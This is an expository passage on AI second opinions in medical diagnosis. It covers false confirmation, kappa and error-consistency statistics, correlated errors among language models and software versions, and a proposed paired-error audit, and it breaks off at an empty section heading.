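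If agreement and disagreement with the AI carried the same burden, a physician would need a human colleague's opinion in both cases. Every diagnosis would then take two physicians and an AI, and the AI would slow the work down. Jongsma and Sand see this as a possible reason to reject the rule. They prefer to make AI systems easier to interpret and to train physicians to watch for falling accuracy and poor input data. They also think opacity matters less where the link between the visible signs and the disease is well understood, as in judging skin cancer by eye.

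Agreement and disagreement don't leave the same risk, however. With the accuracies assumed above, the man's chance of a bleed after the radiologist clears his scan is 1 in 82. If the AI clears it too, and the two err independently, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 1 in 730.

If the AI flags the scan, the chance is 1 in 10, so Kempt and Nagel have good reason to want a second radiologist to review disputed scans first. But if the AI makes exactly the same mistakes as the radiologist, its all-clear adds no information and the chance stays at 1 in 82. A physician can't tell from one matching answer whether the AI shares the radiologist's mistakes, which supports Jongsma and Sand's caution.

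### False confirmation

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, give the missing case a name. False confirmation occurs when an AI agrees with a clinician's wrong diagnosis. It is one of three ways in which a physician and an AI can go wrong together, and the only one in which the rule of disagreement doesn't bring in a colleague:

| Physician | AI | Name of the error | Under the rule of disagreement |
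|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | True conflict | A second physician looks |
| Right | Wrong | False conflict | A second physician looks |
| Wrong | Wrong, same diagnosis | False confirmation | Nobody looks again |

The evidence comes from a small experiment in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2024 paper. Eleven physicians judged whether each of ten children had recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation based on risk factors such as daycare attendance and parental smoking. Rosenbacke had set the AI to be wrong in 40% of cases. False confirmation affected 22% of the diagnoses, and no physician questioned the AI when it agreed with them without giving an explanation. One said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning."

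The explanations led a physician to question a falsely confirmed diagnosis in only one case out of 48. They also made physicians more willing to accept the AI's answer both in true conflicts, where it was correct, and in false conflicts, where it was wrong. Since Rosenbacke chose the AI's error rate, the 22% doesn't show how often false confirmation happens in hospitals. The physicians' failure to question false confirmations is more informative, though there were only eleven physicians.

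To estimate the frequency in practice, the 2024 paper multiplies two error rates. If the physician is right with probability a and the AI with probability b, the share of false confirmations is

(1 − a) × (1 − b).

This gives a 1% chance of false confirmation for two readers who are each right 90% of the time, and a 25% chance for two who are each right half the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the rule of disagreement is safe enough when the AI is more than 95% accurate, because false confirmation then stays below 3%.

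The formula assumes that the two readers make their errors independently. If they find the same patients difficult, the true figure can be as high as the smaller of the two error rates. Two readers who are each 90% accurate and make identical mistakes would both be wrong about 10% of patients, ten times the estimate. They would also never disagree, so the rule would never trigger another review. The formula can also overestimate the figure, because it treats every pair of wrong answers as agreement. That is correct for a yes-or-no question, but if one reader wrongly suspects pneumonia and the other wrongly suspects heart failure, they disagree and a second physician looks at the case.

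Rosenbacke and colleagues still want to use AI for second opinions. They recommend that physicians decide before they consult it, that hospitals add prompts to remind physicians that they and the AI may both be wrong, and that physicians examine the AI's explanations critically. An explanation could expose a false confirmation if it showed that the AI had focused on the wrong place, as with the streak on the right of the scan. It would be less useful when the physician and the AI both miss a bleed, because there would be no finding to highlight.

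### A patient's right to a second opinion

So far the physician or the hospital decides when to ask for another opinion. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, would let the patient decide. Their argument has five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions.
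3. Competing rights, such as informed consent and the right to refuse AI diagnosis altogether, protect patients less effectively.
4. A right to a second opinion is an effective way for patients to protect themselves against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against such a right.

They conclude that patients should have this right whenever AI is involved in their diagnosis, and that the health service should have a duty to arrange the second opinion.

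The argument for the third premise is that a patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but loses its benefits, whereas one who asks for a second opinion can keep the benefits and may get an error corrected. The second premise is just as true of physicians, so Ploug and Holm need a reason to single out AI. They argue that a patient can't contest an AI's unexplained diagnosis the way he can contest a doctor's, that physicians who work with AI may come to rely on it and lose the skill to check it, and that an AI repeats its mistakes.

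The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Ploug and Holm say that patients typically seek a second opinion when much is at stake and they doubt the first. The man whom the AI has flagged may well have doubts, but a man whose bleed both the radiologist and the AI missed probably has none, even though he is the one in danger. A right that patients have to invoke will therefore correct false alarms more often than false reassurance.

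Ploug and Holm think another AI system could give the second opinion instead of a physician, as long as it is independent of the first system. It would cost less and might be more accurate than physicians who are out of practice. But a physician could offer reasons, and patients may trust a physician more. For now, Ploug and Holm see offering a choice between the two as a way to balance these considerations, but they think the evidence may eventually favour offering only the AI.

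In place of an explanation of the diagnosis, they would give patients four kinds of information:

- what data the system uses
- what biases it may have
- how well it performs
- how the work is divided between the system and the staff

The man with the headache could learn that the AI analyses only the scan, that it does worse on images from older scanners, that half its flags are correct and that a radiologist makes the final decision. This would help him decide whether to ask for another opinion, but it wouldn't tell him why the AI flagged his scan. Ploug and Holm accept this limit. They also argue that patients should have a right to choose a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to be better, alongside the existing European right to refuse one.

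### Asking the same model again

Ploug and Holm conclude that a model can't give a second opinion on its own diagnosis, so the second system has to be a different one. A "locked" model, which doesn't change after its release, always gives the same output for the same input. If it misses the man's bleed once, it will miss it every time it analyses that scan. A model that keeps learning would rarely change enough between the two readings to make a difference, and Ploug and Holm would find it worrying if it did.

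Some writers think a physician can give a second opinion on her own diagnosis, because she may notice on reflection what she overlooked before. But by their own definition a second opinion has to be independent, and she can't forget her first one. Reconsidering her diagnosis is useful, but it isn't an independent second opinion.

Language models seem to weaken the point about locked models. They usually choose their words partly at random, so the same locked model can give two different diagnoses for the same description of a patient. A hospital could run the model ten times and take the most common answer.

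However, a model whose answers vary between runs can still tend to make errors on the same patients. For example, a model might always be right about 75 of 100 patients but give the wrong diagnosis in 80% of runs for each of the other 25. In a single run, it would make about 20 errors. If the hospital ran it again on those 20 patients, it would be wrong about 16 of them. A second reader with the same overall error rate but independent errors would be wrong about only four. Taking the most common answer from many runs would be worse than using a single run for the 25 difficult patients, because that answer would almost always be wrong.

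Running the same model several times can remove occasional errors on patients it usually gets right. If the answers vary widely, the doctor can tell that the model's output is uncertain. Ten identical answers show that the model is consistent, but they could all be wrong.

Giving the model different roles doesn't solve the problem either. In the Karolinska Institutet interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), the researcher Farhad Abtahi notes that a model playing a cardiologist and then a neurologist keeps the same biases from its training. He criticizes Microsoft's MAI-DxO for this reason, because it uses one model to play a panel of physicians.

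### Many models instead of an explanation

*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) proposes instead asking many different models and showing the doctor where they disagree. The MEDLEY system sends the same case to more than 30 language models and sorts their suggestions into primary diagnoses (given by at least 30% of the models), alternatives (10% to 29%) and minority views (below 10%). Systems that combine several models usually merge their answers into one, but MEDLEY keeps the minority views and labels each with the background of the model it came from.

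Abtahi presents this as a substitute for explanations. Like the critics of heat maps, he fears false confidence, because language models write plausible justifications for wrong answers. He counts agreement among several independent models as evidence for the diagnosis, and disagreement as a sign to the doctor that the case is uncertain.

The paper illustrates the idea with an invented patient, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and a fever that comes and goes. Three models suggest common conditions, and a fourth suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that a doctor outside the Middle East might not consider. A system that reported only the most common answer would have left it out.

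Abtahi and colleagues also ran the models on 12 invented cases. They warn that the results are not a measure of accuracy, and they haven't tested MEDLEY on real patients. Even so, the results raise a problem for the claim that agreement is evidence. In half of the cases, the diagnosis that most models gave differs from the disease after which the case is named:

| Name of the case | Leading diagnosis | Share of models |
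|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Congestive heart failure | 95% |
| Behçet's disease | Deep vein thrombosis | 95% |
| Wilson's disease | Post-traumatic stress disorder | 90% |
| Haemochromatosis | Atrial fibrillation | 85% |
| Autoimmune encephalitis | G6PD deficiency with haemolytic anaemia | 85% |
| Acute porphyria | Meningitis or meningoencephalitis | 65% |

Some of these answers may be partly right. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, can damage the heart, and haemochromatosis, an overload of iron, can disturb its rhythm. In those cases the models may have named a complication and missed its cause. But Wilson's disease is a build-up of copper that can cause psychiatric symptoms, and treating the patient for trauma would not remove the copper. If the case names are the intended answers, some of the strongest agreement in the experiment was on a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

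The planned display could make this worse. To avoid overwhelming doctors, Abtahi would show them only the leading diagnosis and a measure of uncertainty unless they ask for more, and would simplify the display further when most models agree. In the Wilson's case, a doctor would see post-traumatic stress disorder with 90% agreement and have little reason to look further, even though she needed to.

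The experiment also casts doubt on choosing models by country of origin. About 65% of the models were American. In the case of familial Mediterranean fever, European models mentioned the disease an average of 2.0 times each, compared with 5.6 for American models. Abtahi and colleagues infer that the choice of training data matters more than a model's country of origin. By default, a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combined all the answers into the final report, so a mistake in its summary could reach the doctor however varied the panel was.

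### When the disagreement is about treatment

All of these proposals assume that there is a correct diagnosis to find. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe a case in which the diagnosis is settled but the doctor and the AI disagree about treatment. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Untreated clots in the lung can kill, but small ones may not need treatment. Blood thinners, the usual treatment, are risky for this patient because of kidney disease and previous bleeding in the gut.

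An imaginary AI called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians and has been in use for five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would instead monitor the patient closely without giving drugs. Pozzi and colleagues consider three ways to resolve the disagreement and find fault with each as a general policy.

Deferring to the AI would discard information that only the doctor has. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones, but Dr. Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also think that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated.

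Guidelines that let doctors overrule an AI rarely specify when doctors should do so. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could use that freedom to ignore a good recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 2015 crash at the Alton Towers theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues found hardly any research on patients harmed because a doctor overruled a correct AI.

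Asking a second physician, as Kempt and Nagel propose, takes time that a patient with a clot may not have. The second physician might also suggest a third treatment, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. The two doctors could then discuss their reasons with each other, but not with PE-TER.

Pozzi and colleagues think all three approaches wrongly assume that one side must win the disagreement. They would rather Dr. Parker ask why her recommendation differs from PE-TER's. She and PE-TER may have different evidence, since the system may not have what the patient told her. They may weigh the same evidence differently. Or their recommendations may be meant to prevent different harms, a worse clot in PE-TER's case and a bleed in Dr. Parker's. She might then decide on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first.

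A compromise between two opinions is not necessarily safer than either. If the patient's gut is likely to bleed on any dose, a short course could cause the bleeding Dr. Parker feared. She has to judge the short course on its own merits, and knowing why PE-TER recommended the full dose would help her do that.

Their approach therefore needs at least some transparency. Dr. Parker can't tell whether PE-TER's recommendation took the earlier bleeding into account. A list of the data the system uses, the first of Ploug and Holm's four kinds of information, would show her whether it had access to the patient's history. She would need an explanation of this particular recommendation to find out how much the history affected it. Pozzi and colleagues concede that such explanations can mislead, and that a system becomes harder to understand as it uses more kinds of evidence.

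The case also doesn't refute the rule of disagreement for diagnoses, which is what Kempt and Nagel wrote it for. A later scan or biopsy can often show who was right about a diagnosis, but no test can show how much risk of bleeding a patient should accept to avoid a risk from a clot.

### What makes one AI independent of another

Ploug and Holm's proposal requires a model or algorithm "substantially independent" of the first, but they don't say how a hospital would recognise one. The proposal depends on what makes one AI system's diagnosis independent of another's, which they leave to later research.

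The simplest test of whether a second system is independent of the first is whether it comes from a different company. This test is weak because both companies may have trained their systems on the same public collection of scans. Abtahi would look for different developers, training data and designs. Even then, radiologists may have labelled both sets of training scans. If they tended to overlook thin rims of blood along the skull, both systems will have learned to call those scans normal.

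Pozzi and colleagues suggest that an AI and a clinician count as independent sources if they rely on different signs. An AI that analyses the scan and a doctor who tests the man's reflexes are less likely to make the same mistake than two systems that analyse the same scan. If he moved during the scan and blurred the image, both systems could miss the bleed, even if their designs were very different.

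The usefulness of a second opinion depends on whether an error by one reader makes an error by the other more likely. Knowing how two systems were built can give a hospital reason to expect shared errors, but the hospital would have to run both systems on the same patients and check their results against a reference standard to find out how often those errors occur.

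## How agreement and shared error are measured

Once two readers have judged the same patients without seeing each other's answers, and the hospital has checked both against the reference standard, each patient falls into one of four groups:

| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A right | Both right (a) | Only B wrong (b) |
| System A wrong | Only A wrong (c) | Both wrong (d) |

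A and B could be two AI systems, or one of them could be a radiologist. When only one is wrong, the disagreement gives staff a chance to notice the mistake. When both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree, and nobody has a reason to look again. If N is the total number of patients, the table gives these measures:

- Raw agreement, for a yes-or-no question, is (a + d) / N.
- The shared-error rate is d / N.
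- The expected shared-error rate is A's error rate times B's, or (c + d) / N × (b + d) / N. This is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent.
- The ratio of the shared-error rate to the expected rate is 1 if the errors are independent. A ratio of 2 means that A and B are wrong together twice as often as independence predicts.

A hospital can calculate raw agreement by comparing the two systems' answers, without knowing what any patient had. But the figure combines the patients both systems got right with the patients both got wrong.

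Cohen's kappa, the most common refinement, also needs only the answers. Two readers who both clear most patients will agree often, even if they choose at random whom to flag. If A flags a share p of the patients and B flags a share q, the agreement expected by chance is

chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q),

and kappa is

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

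Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance predicts.

### Two systems and 10,000 patients

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and systems A and B each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Each system flags 90 diseased patients and 990 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%.

The value of a second flag depends on how far the errors overlap. If the systems err independently within the diseased and the healthy, B also flags 90% of the diseased patients that A flagged and 10% of the healthy ones. Now suppose instead that B repeats 95% of A's true positives and half of its false positives. Each system is exactly as accurate as before, but the patients are distributed differently (the figures are averages, so some include half a patient):

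| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, both flag | 81 | 85.5 |
| Diseased, only one flags | 18 | 9 |
| Diseased, both miss | 1 | 5.5 |
| Healthy, both flag | 99 | 495 |
| Healthy, only one flags | 1,782 | 990 |
| Healthy, both clear | 8,019 | 8,415 |

These counts give the following results:

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 90% |
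| Kappa | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Share of double flags that are correct | 45% | 14.7% |
| Diseased patients missed by both | 1 in 100 | 5.5 in 100 |
| Shared-error rate | 1% | 5% |
| Ratio to the expected rate | 1 | 5 |

Higher agreement has made the second opinion less informative. A second flag raises the chance of disease from 8.3% to 45% when errors are independent, but only to 14.7% when they overlap. With overlapping errors, more than five times as many diseased patients also get two all-clears. A hospital that follows Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement might still prefer the overlapping pair, because the hospital would send 999 patients to a second physician instead of 1,800.

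The second system still has some use when errors overlap. One in 892 patients cleared by A alone has the disease, compared with one in 1,531 cleared by both. But a hospital that assumed the errors were independent would expect one in 8,020 patients cleared by both to have it.

Kappa can also be higher because both systems are more accurate. If both had 99% sensitivity and specificity and erred independently, kappa would be 0.49, almost the same as for the overlapping pair, and 99% of the cases flagged by both would be true positives. From kappa alone, a hospital could not tell whether it had two excellent systems or two mediocre ones that share errors.

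### Why kappa falls when a disease is rare

Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. If the two systems with 90% sensitivity and specificity err independently, they agree on 82% of patients at any prevalence, but kappa varies widely:

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.01 |

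For two independent readers with the same sensitivity and specificity, the formula simplifies to

kappa = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (p × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of patients each reader flags. As the disease becomes rarer, the top of the fraction approaches zero. The bottom does not, because each reader goes on flagging about 10% of the healthy patients. Almost all flags are then false alarms, and independent false alarms rarely coincide.

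Statisticians call this the base rate problem or the kappa paradox. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* therefore recommends that researchers who can choose the cases for a reliability study include similar numbers of positive and negative ones. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but the result no longer reflects the mix of patients a clinic will see. A common rule of thumb, repeated in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), counts kappa values above 0.6 as high agreement. By that standard, the same two systems agree well in a study where half the patients are ill but hardly at all in a screening programme, where few are.

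Xie (2013) describes a second paradox, which Feinstein and Cicchetti made well known in 1990, in which kappa can be higher when two readers differ more in how often they give each answer. Suppose two radiologists agree on 80 of 100 scans, flagging 40 and clearing 40. If each alone flags 10 of the other 20, kappa is 0.60. If one radiologist alone flags all 20, kappa rises to 0.62, even though she now flags 60 scans in total and her colleague flags 40.

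One remedy is to report agreement on positive and negative answers separately. When system A flags a patient, system B flags the same patient 17% of the time if their errors are independent and 54% of the time if their errors overlap. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposes another remedy, a coefficient called AC1 that is more stable when agreement is high. In the example, AC1 is 0.78 for the pair with independent errors and 0.88 for the pair with overlapping errors. It avoids the very low value for the independent pair but still ranks the overlapping pair higher. No coefficient based on the answers alone can show whether two systems that agree are both right or both wrong.

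### Agreement on which cases are difficult

Researchers with a reference standard can apply kappa to whether each answer was right, instead of to the answers themselves. This measure, called error consistency, is common in comparisons of human and machine vision. In the example, it is 0 for the independent pair and about 0.45 for the overlapping pair, so it distinguishes them as a hospital would want.

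Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show how to interpret error consistency when both readers are equally accurate. If B copied A's result, right or wrong, on some share of the cases and otherwise succeeded or failed independently, error consistency would equal that share. The overlapping pair behaves as if B copied A on about 45% of patients, even if neither system has ever had access to the other's output.

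The interpretation fails when one reader is much better than the other. Suppose a radiologist misreads 5% of scans and an AI misreads 20%, including every scan she misreads. The AI can never correct her, yet error consistency is only 0.35, because the AI also makes many mistakes that she doesn't. If one reader is perfect, error consistency is zero however accurate the other is. To find out whether an AI would catch its radiologists' mistakes, a hospital needs to know what share of those mistakes the AI repeats, which is 100% in this example.

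Estimating error consistency precisely also requires many cases. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of readers with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, was still about 0.2 wide after 400 cases. Intervals were wider when the readers were almost always right, as good clinicians and AI systems should be, because there were fewer errors to compare.

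### Giving the same wrong answer

On an open question, two readers who are both wrong may still disagree, which warns the doctor. Such questions therefore need a further measure:

same-wrong-answer rate = cases where both give the same wrong answer / cases where both are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. It compares this rate with the rate expected if models picked wrong answers at random. That chance rate is one in three for questions with four options, three of which are wrong, and 12.7% for a second set of questions, most of which had ten options.

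However, medical mistakes are rarely random. A doctor and an AI who both miss a rare disease will often name the common disease it most resembles. They would give the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance even if they had learned medicine from entirely different sources, so a high rate of shared error is weak evidence that one has influenced the other. Shared errors still matter to the patient, because the doctor sees a confident match whether or not there was any influence.

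Multiplying the shared-error rate by the same-wrong-answer rate gives the actual frequency of false confirmation, which corrects Rosenbacke and colleagues' estimate. If a physician and an AI both misdiagnose 5% of patients and give the same wrong diagnosis in 60% of those cases, false confirmation affects 3% of patients. For the other 2%, they give different wrong diagnoses, so a second physician is brought in under the rule of disagreement.

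### Hard cases and shared errors

Two readers can share many errors without having anything in common except the patients. Suppose 800 of 1,000 scans are easy and 200 are hard, perhaps because the patient moved. Each reader is wrong about 5% of the easy scans and 30% of the hard ones, which makes 10% overall. Within each group, the errors are independent. Both readers will be wrong about

800 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2 + 18 = 20 scans.

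Multiplying the overall error rates gives only 10 shared errors. The true number is twice that, and almost all of the shared errors are on the hard scans.

The general result comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the computer take the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, considered the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. That share measures the input's difficulty. For two programs picked at random, the chance that both fail is

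(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the rate expected if errors were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the scan example, both terms are 0.01. A low error rate doesn't imply independence, because two readers who are almost always right may still fail together on the few cases that are hard for everyone.

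Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how differences in difficulty between inputs affect a majority vote. In an example they thought realistic, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if their failures were independent, but it would take 17 once differences in difficulty were included. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. The same would apply to a panel of 30 language models if the same misleading symptom leads most models to the wrong answer.

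Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

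Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. The shared faults involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the same mistakes as others.

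Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second possibility would be especially worrying in medicine, because two AI systems that have passed the same kind of test may be left with the same weaknesses. But the experiment involved a single small program, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to others.

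A second reader can still be useful when readers share some errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. A majority vote needs three readers, though. If a hospital has only two and they disagree, it still has to find out who is right.

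A reader's best partner finds different cases hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by different methods and shows that using different methods can make simultaneous failures less likely. Suppose the second reader in the earlier example has trouble with a different set of 200 scans. Both readers would then be wrong about 7.5 scans in 1,000 on average, fewer than the 10 expected if their errors were independent. This is the statistical case for pairing an AI that analyses the scan with a doctor who examines the patient, as Pozzi and colleagues suggest.

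### What counts as too much agreement

If readers share errors because some scans are blurred, it is debatable whether they agree "too much", because the answer depends on the baseline. The pair in the example above makes twice as many shared errors as expected for readers who find all scans equally difficult, but exactly as many as expected for readers who find the same 200 scans hard.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that every finding of excess agreement depends on such a choice. Monoculture is their term for a situation in which AI models give the same outputs more often than they should. The simplest baseline uses only the models' accuracies. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share

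p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

of the questions. Jo and colleagues compared this kind of baseline with one borrowed from educational testing, which also allows for difficulty. It estimates the probability that model j answers question i correctly from

aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ,

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. They applied both to the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 exam questions. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

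That result doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty of each question has to be estimated from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed unrelated, although they probably have similar designs and training. The analysis had classed the questions they all got wrong as very hard. When Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions, the OpenAI models' similarity became visible.

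The same could happen with head scans. If every system in a comparison learned from radiologists who overlook thin rims of blood, the analysis would class scans with such bleeds as hard. The systems' shared misses would then no longer count as excess agreement. An analyst would need a reader with different training to find out that the scans are not hard for everyone.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, an analyst could give each scan its own hidden type that determines exactly which systems will be right about it. Once the type is known, one system's answer adds no information about another's, so the systems count as independent by definition. An analyst using this baseline could never detect a shared fault, but would find shared faults almost everywhere with a baseline that ignores difficulty.

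A case can be hard for systems that share training data and not for others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies errors that all the models in a group make on the same case. Its central example is a small group of people who are missing from the training data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of bleeding. A training set of 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing no such patient. If two companies use the same set, there is a 37% chance that neither system was trained on this form. If each company collects its own 1,000 scans, that chance falls to 14%. Two systems trained without such scans could be very accurate overall and still fail on the same few patients.

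Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their baseline with a theory of how the errors arise, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and try to explain any differences in the results. The choice of baseline doesn't change how many diseased patients both systems miss, and that number determines whether two all-clears are safe enough. The baseline does matter when a hospital considers replacing one of the systems. If the shared errors come from blurred scans, another AI that analyses the same scans will probably make them too, and a repeat scan would help more. If they come from shared training data, a system trained on other patients might catch them.

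### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want each hospital to measure shared errors before it adopts a language model as a second reader. The audit has four steps:

1. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan for each case before they see the model's output.
2. The hospital runs a locked version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance.
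4. They sort the cases into shared successes, errors by the clinician alone, errors by the model alone, and shared errors.

The model might have corrected the errors that only the clinician made, but a clinician who defers to the model might adopt the errors that only the model made. The hospital then repeats the audit with clinicians who use the model, because the answers of the two can stop being independent once they interact. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

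Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), which is 2.1 times the expected rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio is above 1.2, which here means a shared-error rate above about 0.86%. The whole confidence interval is above that limit, so this model would fail. They also want a stricter limit for cases in which an error could cause serious harm. If a model passes and later disagrees with a clinician, they would send the case to an independent second clinician, much as Kempt and Nagel would.

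The ratio uses the simplest baseline, so it can overstate or understate shared error. Suppose 10% of patients have a bleed, and a radiologist and an AI each have 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If their errors are independent among patients with a bleed and among those without, their ratio is still 2.0, because both err more often on patients with a bleed. The hospital would reject the AI for sharing the radiologist's errors, even though the AI is no more likely to miss a bleed the radiologist missed than any other bleed.

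The opposite mistake, passing a pair that shares serious errors, is more dangerous. If the two systems with 90% sensitivity and specificity miss the same 10 diseased patients, but their false alarms coincide only by chance, they share 10 misses and 99 false alarms. That makes 109 shared errors in 10,000 cases, when 100 would be expected if their errors were independent. The ratio is 1.09, so the pair passes, even though system B never catches a disease that system A has missed. The separate limit for serious harm could prevent this, provided the hospital counts missed diseases separately from false alarms.

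Counting them separately makes it harder to find enough cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, even without separate counts, a pair with truly independent errors and the error rates in their example would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. A pair passes only if the top of the confidence interval is below the limit. In 1,000 cases, that allows at most two shared errors, but independence predicts about seven. With 20,000 cases, an independent pair would pass 60% of the time. If the interval includes the limit, Amoei and colleagues would have the hospital review more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

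Rare diseases need still larger audits. In the example with 10,000 patients, only 100 had the disease. If the audit finds that both systems missed one of those 100, the true rate of shared misses could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%, which includes both near-independence and heavy overlap. The problem is extreme for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs of this kind fail independently.

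To find shared misses, an audit has to follow up patients whom both readers cleared, most of whom will be healthy. Using other radiologists' opinions as the reference standard would be cheaper, but if those radiologists overlook the same thin rims of blood, the audit will count the shared errors as correct readings.

Amoei and colleagues describe their proposal as conceptual and have not yet tried it in a hospital. To their knowledge, nobody has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a locked language model using cases from a hospital that planned to use the model.

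## Case-by-case comparisons of AI systems and clinicians

Several studies have had two or more readers judge the same cases and compared their answers with a reference standard, much as in the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose. Some compare AI systems with one another, and others compare them with clinicians. Few report how often two readers were both wrong about the same case, though one can sometimes calculate this from the published figures.

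### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues compared language models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. On Stanford University's leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. On Hugging Face's, 349 models answered about 12,000. When two models were both wrong on a Stanford question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, the rates were 42% and 13%.

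A regression shows which features go with a higher rate of identical wrong answers:

| Feature of the pair | Stanford | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2 points | +7 points |
| Same underlying architecture | not recorded | +8 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

On the Stanford questions, the independence of two models' errors depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. A hospital would have gained only a little independence by buying its second model from a different company, and would have lost more by insisting that both be highly accurate. A model from Google and one from the firm Writer even gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

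The link between accuracy and shared errors may be partly harmless. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may be mostly those with one tempting wrong answer. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, so that two good models are both marked wrong for giving the right answer. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, and it tested models on exam questions rather than real patients.

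### Image models built from the same parts

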